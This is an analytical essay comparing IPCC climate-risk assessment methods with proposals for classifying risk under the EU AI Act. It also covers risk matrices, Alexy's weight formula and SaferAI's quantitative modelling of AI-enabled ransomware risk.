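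Deciding where the colours change is difficult. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* uses the Amazon forest as an example. More trees are dying, the forest is absorbing less carbon and fires are getting bigger, so the risk is probably already above "undetectable". But land clearance also contributes to these changes, which makes it harder to say how much is due to warming.

Early IPCC risk diagrams showed the temperatures at which each risk moved from one level to the next. Their authors chose these temperatures by discussion and did not document how. Critics doubted that another group would have drawn the same diagram. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, describes the more formal procedure used for the IPCC's 2019 report on land. The report's authors first put evidence from more than 300 papers into a shared database and agreed on what each risk level meant. For example,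 a risk could count as moderate if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people. Eight experts then privately estimated the transition temperatures for each risk and gave their reasons. They saw everyone's anonymous answers, could revise their own, and finally met with a facilitator to discuss each transition until they agreed.

A report on the oceans published the same year used scores instead. It added points for factors that increased the risk from rising seas, such as coastal erosion and the density of buildings, subtracted points for responses such as sea walls and relocation, and converted the totals into colours. Scoring makes the reasoning easier to follow, but there is no natural way to weigh a point for erosion against a point for a sea wall.

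The judgements have changed a lot over time. In 2001, the IPCC judged that the risk of large, abrupt events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, would become high at about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 it had lowered that threshold to below 2°C. Zommers and colleagues attribute most such changes to new evidence, though the definitions also changed.

Marbaix and colleagues have collected all the embers in a database. Excluding cases that assume a lot of adaptation, half of the assessed risks go from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2 to 2.3°C of warming. But the regional embers cover only about half of the world, and the reports do not always explain why the experts chose a particular temperature.

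The ember levels are categories, like the AI Act's tiers, but a "high" level applies to a specific risk at a specific temperature and creates no legal duties.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses two scales for uncertainty. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed range:

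| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC keeps its confidence and likelihood scales separate so that authors can report a finding even when they cannot give it a probability. Confidence depends partly on how precise a claim is. Reisinger and colleagues point out that authors may be highly confident that further warming will increase a risk, but less confident that the risk becomes high at a particular temperature.

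### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. The next year it projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could do little with such a wide range unless they knew the odds. He argued that if experts refused to estimate the odds, people who knew much less would do it instead.

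Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Physicists can estimate how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide from measurements and repeated model runs, but nobody can estimate the politics of 2080 that way. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that probabilities for scenarios would look scientific without having a scientific basis.

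A made-up example shows why both sides had a point. Suppose the chance of more than 3°C of warming is 80% in a high scenario, 30% in a medium one and 2% in a low one. With equal weights, the overall chance is 37%. With weights of 5%, 60% and 35%, it is 23%. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall has to weight the scenarios somehow, since even ignoring the high one gives it a weight of zero. This supports Schneider. But the physics is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from guesses about society. And a government choosing its emissions policy needs to know the consequences of each option, not how likely it is to choose each one.

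The argument over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios resumed with RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Many studies presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the scenario would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use. Fewer people might have mistaken it for a forecast if it had carried a low probability from the start.

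Van Vuuren and colleagues have now dropped emissions that high as implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. In May 2026, President Trump declared that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, reply that the IPCC doesn't own the scenarios and has made no such admission. In August, the administration proposed removing references to the highest scenarios from the US National Climate Assessment. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, calls the proposal "a serious mistake".

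One can agree with the modellers that very high emissions now look implausible and still share Dessler's worry. Very high warming still looks plausible because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Planners who stopped studying 4°C of warming would be ignoring an outcome that lower emissions could still produce. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that such extremes could dominate any estimate of climate losses.

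Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They note that other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but argue that these rely on subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", however, and expect the scenarios at the edges of their range to be less likely than those in the middle. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible under this definition is itself a rough judgement of probability. Schneider seems to have been right that such judgements are hard to avoid, but that doesn't mean anyone can make them precise.

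Some planners try to work without scenario probabilities. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) covers a family of methods for cases where people cannot agree on the odds, which the IPCC has increasingly drawn on. A coastal town might build a modest sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and decide in advance how much sea level rise would trigger the extension. The town then needs to measure sea level accurately, but it doesn't need a probability for each scenario.

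### What the method rests on

Climate assessment has advantages that many other fields lack. One is that it can draw on physical processes, such as carbon dioxide trapping heat, that work the same way whatever people believe or forecast.

Climate scientists also have a long record to work with. They can compare today's temperatures with those of 1850–1900 and run a model over the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. In the new round of climate modelling, many models will calculate the carbon dioxide in the air from emissions instead of taking it as given, so their results for past decades may drift from the measurements. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to report this drift and not to correct it artificially, because it shows how well each model handles the carbon cycle.

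Many research groups run the same scenarios on their own models, which can reveal an error in one model. The groups share some methods and computer code, so agreement among twenty models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were fully independent.

Global temperature is also a common scale for the whole field. Zommers and colleagues explain that the IPCC chose it for the embers because researchers could relate it to both greenhouse gases and studies of the damage. A biologist studying coral and an economist studying harvests can therefore put their results on the same axis.

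These advantages are much greater for the hazard than for the other determinants. No physical law determines how many people will move to a flood plain or whether a city will maintain its sirens. For such questions, climate researchers rely on stories about society and on expert judgement, as an analyst of a new technology would have to. Researchers in a field without physical models, long records or a common scale could still borrow the determinants and the interaction types, but they would have to rely on judgement for the hazard as well.

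## The climate framework applied to AI

In a proposal first published in 2023 and developed in 2024, Novelli and colleagues would keep the AI Act's four risk tiers but assign them to scenarios instead of fields of use. The same system could be high-risk in one place and minimal-risk in another, depending on what could go wrong, who or what would be harmed, what makes them vulnerable and which safeguards already exist.

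They mainly object that the Act settles the balance between competing values in advance. For example, lawmakers put exam-grading software in the high-risk tier, and so decided for every school that protecting pupils is worth the cost of the safeguards, whether or not a teacher checks the grades.

An analyst first builds a scenario from the determinants of climate risk (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response) and uses a risk matrix to find its tier. The analyst then checks whether that tier's restrictions are proportionate to the values at stake.

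### A tool that predicts reoffending

The worked example is software that estimates, during a criminal trial, how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

| Determinant | Drivers in the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opaque model, unreliable predictions, outdated or incomplete training data, a score that does not measure what it should |
| Exposure | Defendants, and principles such as equality, culpability and the right to a defence |
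| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, poverty, lack of education, and courts that do not understand the software |
| Response | Data standards, bias checks, human oversight, rules against using certain inputs |
| Outside risks | Unclear liability, lawsuits, lost investment, badly designed regulation |

The drivers of risk interact in the ways that Simpson and colleagues described for the climate. Poor data might lead software that predicts reoffending to overestimate it in one ethnic group. If the model is also opaque, nobody may notice the error, so the two hazards compound. The same data would do less damage in a transparent system because someone could spot the error and correct it. Hazards can also compound with vulnerability, since software trained on the records of a society that discriminates will tend to discriminate too.

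Responses to a risk can reduce harm or cause it. A rule against using postcodes removes an input that may reveal a defendant's ethnicity. But if designers remove all personal information to make the software fairer, the software may ignore a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation.

The last row covers risks from outside the system. If a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison too long, the developer or the court may face a lawsuit, and investors may abandon similar products. Novelli and colleagues also count the risks that regulation creates. Banning the software would remove its benefits and leave courts relying on whatever replaced it. An analyst evaluating a ban would therefore need an estimate of the baseline risk, which here comes from the mistakes judges make without the software, but the example does not include one.

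### From drivers to a tier

Hazards and responses determine how likely a harm is, while hazards, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it is. This division is slightly too simple. Judges who do not understand the software count as a vulnerability, so under the framework they affect only severity, but surely their main effect is to make a wrongful detention more likely. A quick appeal counts as a response, so it should affect only likelihood, but it reduces severity by shortening a wrongful detention.

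The analyst then looks up the likelihood and severity in this matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
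| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

The example skips the hardest step, getting from the list of drivers to a cell in this table. Novelli and colleagues give no rule for turning opaque models and poor data into a percentage, and they never give the reoffending software a likelihood or a severity. They assume that it belongs in the unacceptable tier, where the draft of the Act they were using had placed it. Under the matrix, it would fall in that tier only if it had at least a 40% chance of major harm or a 60% chance of serious harm.

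Whether that is plausible depends on what the percentage refers to, which the matrix does not specify. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that rain falls on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, in which case rain at some point is almost certain. They point out that the chance of harm from an AI system can likewise be low for a single interaction but high over a year.

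Suppose the software causes a serious harm to 1 defendant in 1,000, and a court uses it on 1,000 defendants a year. The same software is in the minimal tier based on the chance of harm per defendant, which is 0.1%, but in the unacceptable tier based on the chance of at least one such harm in a year, which is 63%.

### Testing the matrix

Even with an agreed unit, the matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a major harm counts as 100, a serious one as 50, a moderate one as 20 and a light one as 5. A major harm with a 19% likelihood has an expected value of 19, and the matrix puts it in the limited tier. A light harm with a 65% likelihood has an expected value of only 3.25 but is placed in the high tier. So the smaller risk would get the full set of safeguards, while the larger would need little more than a disclosure notice.

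Three risks of exactly the same expected size can also end up in three different tiers:

| Harm | Value | Likelihood | Expected harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 100 | 9% | 9 | Limited |
| Serious | 50 | 18% | 9 | Minimal |
| Moderate | 20 | 45% | 9 | High |

Here the matrix is most lenient towards the rarer and more severe harms. Rejecting expected harm as a measure, on the grounds that an average hides rare disasters, would therefore make the matrix look worse. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act itself puts severity first. The Act bans some practices because of how badly they interfere with people's rights, and probability usually comes in later, as a possible reason to relax the rules. In the matrix, a harm with a likelihood below 20% cannot be rated above the limited tier, however severe it is.

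Much of the trouble comes from the width of that lowest band, which includes likelihoods of both one in a million and one in six, even though the second is about 167,000 times greater. Engineers usually avoid this by using a logarithmic scale. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten when the axes have numbers. Five such bands could distinguish likelihoods of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even then, the size of the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell, so the Ministry of Defence considers the matrix too coarse for checking whether a system meets a numerical safety requirement.

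This matters especially for general-purpose models. Novelli and colleagues think these models can be regulated in detail only through scenarios, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. But many of the worst harms people fear from them, such as help with a biological weapon, probably have a yearly likelihood well below 20%, so the matrix would put them in the limited or minimal tier.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

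Some of these faults are specific to this matrix, but others affect all risk matrices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix may give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Two people can also rate the same risk in opposite ways, because they have to decide for themselves what counts as "severe".

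The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why no choice of colours can make every cell of a risk matrix contain only risks of similar size. On a plot of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, which must cut through cells because their borders are horizontal and vertical.

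Cox asked what a matrix could still do well and proposed three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
- **Consistent colouring:** as far as a grid allows, risks of equal size get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

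The matrix for the AI Act meets the first condition. With the illustrative values above, the smallest unacceptable risk is a 60% chance of serious harm, which has an expected value of 30. The largest minimal risk is a chance of serious harm just below 20%, which has an expected value of almost 10. The matrix also meets the second condition, because a high or limited cell always lies between minimal and unacceptable. It therefore separates minimal from unacceptable risks, and its errors involve the middle tiers. Those errors still matter, because the difference between limited and high determines whether a company has to do a risk assessment.

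The matrix fails the third condition. Cox proved that if both scales start at zero, a matrix meeting all three conditions must give the lowest rating to every cell in the left column and the bottom row. This matrix rates three of those cells higher, including the one for major harms below 20%. But lowering that cell's rating would move rare major harms from the limited tier to the minimal one, where they would have no safeguards. That is another reason to change the bands before the ratings.

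Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more likely harms tend to be less severe. For example, consider a two-by-two matrix where both scales run from 0 to 1. A risk is rated low if it is below 0.5 on both scales, high if above 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035. Every medium risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every low one, so reversing the matrix's ranking would lead to better decisions.

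AI risks plausibly follow a similar pattern of frequent small mistakes and rare disasters, though nobody has the data to show how closely. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might rate individual cells differently, for example by calling a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20–40% high-risk. Changing a few ratings would be easy, but it would not narrow the lowest band or clarify what the percentages refer to.

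### Weighing the values

In the second stage, the analyst asks whether the restrictions go too far. HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but Novelli and colleagues want to put a number on it for the AI Act. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor tool for this because it usually relies on market prices, which suit fundamental rights badly. Instead they simplify a formula by Robert Alexy, a legal theorist who studies how courts weigh constitutional principles against each other:

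W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

- *I* is how far a tier's restrictions interfere with the value that the system serves, such as public safety. It is 16 for the unacceptable tier, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal.
- *C* is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as privacy. It is 16 if the importance is major, 4 if severe, 2 if moderate and 1 if light.
- *Wx* and *Wy* are the general importance of the first and second value, whatever the scenario, on the same scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16.
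- *W* is the result, the weight of the first value relative to the second in this case.

The top of the fraction is roughly what the restrictions cost, and the bottom is roughly what they protect. Under the proposal, any result from 1 to 4 is acceptable. A result below 1 means the restrictions are too weak for what is at stake, and a result above 4 means they cost too much.

For the reoffending software, the value it serves is safety and the competing value is culpability, the principle that punishment should depend on guilt. Both have a general importance of 4, and protecting culpability in this scenario also scores 4. A ban has an *I* of 16. (The paper attributes this 16 to the "high-risk category", but on its own scale it belongs to a ban.) The result is:

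W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

This is just inside the accepted range, so Novelli and colleagues conclude that the unacceptable tier is appropriate. But they do not try the other tiers. The high tier has an *I* of 4, which gives (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1. This is also inside the range, so both a ban and permission with safeguards pass the test.

| Tier | *I* | *W* if *C* = 4 | *W* if *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
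| Unacceptable | 16 | 4 (accept) | 8 (reject) |
| High | 4 | 1 (accept) | 2 (accept) |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 (reject) | 1 (accept) |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 (reject) | 0.5 (reject) |

The last column shows the result if the analyst rates the importance of protecting culpability as moderate rather than severe. The test then rules out a ban and allows either the high or the limited tier. In both columns the test narrows the choice but leaves more than one tier, and moving one step on one scale changes which tiers remain.

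A rule for breaking ties would help. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as choosing the lowest tier that keeps the risk acceptable, given the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. Here, that reading would favour the high tier over a ban. Alexy's principle of necessity, which the proposal also includes, also favours the high tier, but only if safeguards would protect defendants as well as a ban does, which the two sides would dispute.

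Another problem in the 2024 paper is that two shorter examples give *C* a value of 8, which is not on the scale because it jumps from 4 to 16. In the first example, the result is (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, which is acceptable. Replacing the 8 with 16 gives 2, which is also acceptable, but replacing it with 4 gives 8, which is not. In the second example, the result is (4 × 4) / (8 × 16) = 1/8, so the high tier is much too lenient. Even a ban would score only 1/2, so no tier gives an acceptable result.

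Novelli and colleagues do not claim that anyone can set official numbers for EU rights, and they say analysts could compare the values without numbers. They aim to help people avoid serious imbalances, and an analyst using the formula must at least state which value matters more, and by how much. For simplicity, they omit the term in Alexy's formula for how reliable the underlying claims are. That term may be the one most worth keeping for AI, because the evidence is often limited.

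### What the final Act did instead

The example is based on the May 2023 draft of the Act, which would have banned software that assesses the risk of reoffending from a person's traits and characteristics, including location and past criminal behaviour. The final Act narrows the ban to predictions that rely solely on profiling or personality traits, and Annex III puts most other reoffending tools in the high-risk tier. So a program that scores defendants on a personality profile alone is illegal, but one that also uses verifiable facts about their crimes may be legal with safeguards.

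Lawmakers therefore split one kind of software between two tiers, a small step in the direction Novelli and colleagues wanted. But the dividing line depends on what the prediction relies on and is the same for every court in the EU, so a court's well-trained judges and good data don't affect how its software is classified. Lawmakers also could not have used the weight formula to decide where to draw the line, since both tiers are consistent with it.

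### Who would use it, and at what cost

Novelli and colleagues propose three uses for their method. The first and most ambitious is to apply it across the whole Act. The Commission would choose the main drivers, the outside risks and the general weights of the values, and national authorities would use them to assess individual cases. They consider this use the least practicable of the three, because EU product law is not set up for it. The second is to let companies show that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk. The third is to help companies with the internal risk management that Article 9 requires.

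The second use has become harder since the paper was written. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a low score alone would not exempt a system from the high-risk tier, and most software for predicting reoffending probably could not qualify for an exemption, because it profiles people.

Letting a company calculate its own way out of the high tier also creates a conflict of interest. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". For example, a company could assign zero probability to any harm it has never observed, which would give it a reason to collect as little data as possible. With this matrix, any estimate below 20% would be enough to keep a serious harm in the minimal tier. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a company to pick the most convenient one.

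The method looks most useful for Article 9, where the tier is already settled and the company needs a way to find and reduce its risks. The list of drivers can remind a developer to ask whether judges understand the software, as well as whether the data are accurate, and the answer is useful even if nobody can turn it into a percentage. The method could also fill a gap, since Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU has not presented a specific method for calculating risk under the Act.

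The most practical objection is that the scheme is too complicated. Novelli and colleagues concede that broad fields of use make it easier to approve and monitor products, and that detailed scenarios could discourage companies from investing in AI or using it in the short run. To limit the burden, they suggest that the EU could list the main drivers for each field, software could automate part of the work, and the scheme could start with a few organisations whose systems pose lower risks. They expect the savings from putting fewer harmless systems in the high tier to outweigh the initial costs in the long run.

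That may be right, but they estimate neither the costs nor the savings. The savings would go mainly to companies whose systems drop to a lower tier, while every company that used the method would have to pay for the analysis. National authorities would also need more staff and expertise, and many were not ready even for the simpler system the Act created.

Another worry is that authorities in different countries would put the same product in different tiers, which would undermine the single market. The reply is that some variation is intended, because circumstances differ, and that the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice would limit it. This is convincing when the variation reflects differences between the courts or schools that use the system, but less so when it comes from analysts disagreeing about whether a harm is "moderate" or "serious", which Cox's results suggest would happen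 often.

### Ranking rights instead of weighing them

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that shares two researchers with the 2024 paper. It keeps the reoffending example and its determinants but replaces the weight formula with a ranking of rights. It uses defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information overturns it. For example, the police may have good grounds for using facial recognition until an audit finds that it is biased against a minority.

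The analyst first lists the scenarios in which people might use a system, along with each scenario's features and the legal duties and rights involved. The analyst then marks which rights each scenario promotes and which it demotes. For example, a university might use AI to award scholarships. If it asks students for consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. If it skips consent and selects students by low income, it promotes social assistance but demotes privacy. If it skips consent and selects them by academic performance, it promotes merit but also demotes privacy.

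The analyst then ranks the rights for each scenario and selects the highest-ranked right that the scenario does not demote. In another example, a developer trains a system on patients' records without their consent in order to fight a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second. Because the scenario demotes privacy, the analyst selects public health.

This avoids deciding whether privacy is worth 4 or 16, but Ferrigno and colleagues still use numbers to combine the scenarios into an overall score. Each right's weight is the number of rights in the ranking divided by that right's position. The score is the total weight of the rights that the method selects minus the total weight of those that the scenario demotes. In the pandemic case, public health has a weight of 2/2 = 1 and privacy has a weight of 2/1 = 2, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A developer minimises legal risk by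 choosing the set of scenarios with the highest score.

The score depends heavily on how many rights the analyst lists, so a company could improve its result just by making a longer list. Suppose someone adds three rights to the bottom of the pandemic ranking that the scenario does not demote and that do not conflict with public health. The method selects those too. Privacy now counts for 5, while the four selected rights count for 5/2 + 5/3 + 5/4 + 5/5, or about 6.4. The score rises from −1 to about +1.4, although the patients have lost as much privacy as before.

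Ferrigno and colleagues present their work as a conceptual foundation and leave a complete formal model, efficient algorithms and a practical tool for later. AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative* builds more directly on the 2024 paper. It brings together people from universities and industry to develop realistic risk scenarios and advise policymakers on applying the Act, but its description includes no results. None of these publications reports a trial in which a regulator or company used the method to classify a real system. A useful first trial would ask several teams to classify the same software, used in the same court, and check whether they put the software in the same tier.

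## The case for probabilistic models of AI harm

Novelli and colleagues do not explain how to estimate a likelihood from a list of drivers. Nuclear engineers do this by estimating the likelihood of each step of an accident separately. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace the rise of this approach to the Apollo space programme and argue that AI needs a version of it.

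SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, has developed a detailed method for building probabilistic models of AI harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

Advocates of probabilistic models have one main objection to capability thresholds, which is that nobody can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. A company whose model crosses a threshold adds safeguards, but it doesn't know how much risk they remove or how much is left. If risk were estimated in dollars or deaths a year, a regulator could set a limit and check whether the company stays below it, which isn't possible with a rating such as "low". The US Federal Aviation Administration already sets a numerical limit for aircraft, requiring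 that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If modellers predict that AI will multiply the damage from some attack by ten, and losses then barely change, they have to look for their mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome. When two experts disagree about the total, they can go through the model's steps to find where they differ.

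### Four factors

Murray and colleagues calculate the risk of an attack from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The invented figures below describe a type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
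| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $41.6 million | 4.16 |

The $10 million is the baseline risk, and the other $31.6 million is the uplift from AI. The loss more than quadruples, even though only one factor grows to at least twice its baseline value.

An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attacker has to break in, spread through the network, steal data and lock the files, with chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%. The whole attack then has a 5% chance of success. If AI raises the first three chances to 70%, 50% and 60% and leaves the last unchanged, the overall chance rises to 10.5%.

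How much of the rise comes from each factor? Simple subtraction gives an ambiguous answer. If the chance of success rises before anything else, it adds $11 million. If it rises after everything else, it adds $21.8 million, because by then there are more attacks and each does more harm. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, resolves this by averaging over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order:

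ln 4.16 ≈ ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 + ln 2.1 + ln 1.1

1.425 ≈ 0.405 + 0.182 + 0.742 + 0.095

When each term is divided by the total, the chance of success accounts for 52% of the rise, the number of attackers for 28%, the number of attempts for 13% and the harm for 7%.

These shares explain the rise, but they are a poor guide to where to spend money on defence. Halving any factor would halve the total, so better backups that halved the harm per attack would do as much good as halving the chance of success, even though harm per attack accounts for only 7% of the rise.

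### From scenarios to steps

The full method has six steps:

1. Choose the risk scenarios.
2. Break each one into factors.
3. Estimate the baseline risk.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, as evidence of what an AI model can do.
5. Estimate the uplift for each level of those indicators.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of the total risk.

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues start from types of attacker, target and method, which give 560 combinations. They keep only those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI, which leaves nine scenarios. This selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent spreading malicious code through self-driving cars. The researchers think this is acceptable for the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total. The selection would be harder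 to defend over five years.

They then divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Choosing how many steps to use is hard. An expert who estimates a large step has to consider many things at once, but a very detailed breakdown may leave out a route the expert would have allowed for without thinking about it. Some researchers would instead ask experts about the whole risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe each type of harm would be over five years.

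The steps form a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables pointing to it. Where an attacker has several ways to complete a step, the modeller has to decide how to combine their probabilities. Suppose a fake email works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 40% of the time. If attackers can try both and the outcomes are independent, 58% get in (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). If they can try only one and half choose each, 35% get in.

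Such networks usually include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has listed, like the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. They also treat some factors as independent, so the number of attackers in their model doesn't grow when attacks become more likely to succeed.

### A baseline for ransomware

Murray and colleagues give a full baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies by gangs of about ten people. These are their estimates of the chance that each step succeeds, given that the attacker has got that far:

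| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep in contact with the attacker's servers | 80% | 90% | 100% |
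| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Lock the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. If 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million of harm, the baseline is roughly $102 million of harm a year.

Much of the evidence behind this is poor. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Two sources suggest that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, while a third source puts the figure at 56% or more. The researchers chose 30%. In their notes on several steps, they warn that "source material is weak".

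Analysts can check explicit numbers against each other. The baseline implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. If about 3,000 such criminals each earned that much, ransoms would total roughly $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. A bad estimate of the number of attacks could easily have implied that each gang member earns $5,000 or $50 million a year.

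Murray and colleagues also tested their review process by changing three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The expert reviewer disagreed with all three altered values, but knew that some values might be false and described two of the three as only a little high.

### From test scores to uplift

To estimate the uplift, analysts need evidence of what an AI model can do. Trials that compare people with and without AI are informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers can run cheaply on every new model. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws.

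Researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For a few of the tasks, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step of an attack with help from an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The answers link benchmark scores to risk factors, so anyone can then use a new model's scores to estimate those factors without consulting the experts again.

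This assumes that AI models solve tasks in roughly the order of the ranking, which they don't always do. The leading system on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Some benchmarks are also only loosely related to what they were used to estimate. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate how much AI helps with ransom negotiations, although they considered neither Cybench nor BountyBench ideal for that.

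The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a modified form of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in rounds and learn about each other's answers between rounds.

- **Investigate:** each expert studies the scenario alone, makes a first estimate and writes down the reasons.
- **Discuss:** the group compares its answers, concentrating on trends and large disagreements.
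- **Estimate:** each expert makes a second estimate alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their mind.
- **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the second estimates.

For each estimate, experts answer four questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in the range. The organisers ask the questions this way to reduce overconfidence.

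The procedure takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single scenario, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. To limit the number of estimates, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

### From estimates to a distribution

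The next task is to turn each expert's answers into a curve. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as dollars or attackers they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

They choose *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the expert's range and confidence. In the invented example, a minimum of $50,000, a most likely value of $140,000 and a maximum of $590,000 would give the mean harm of $200,000. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the harm could be much further above that value than below it.

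Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, calculates the risk and records it. After many thousands of repetitions, the recorded risks form a distribution.

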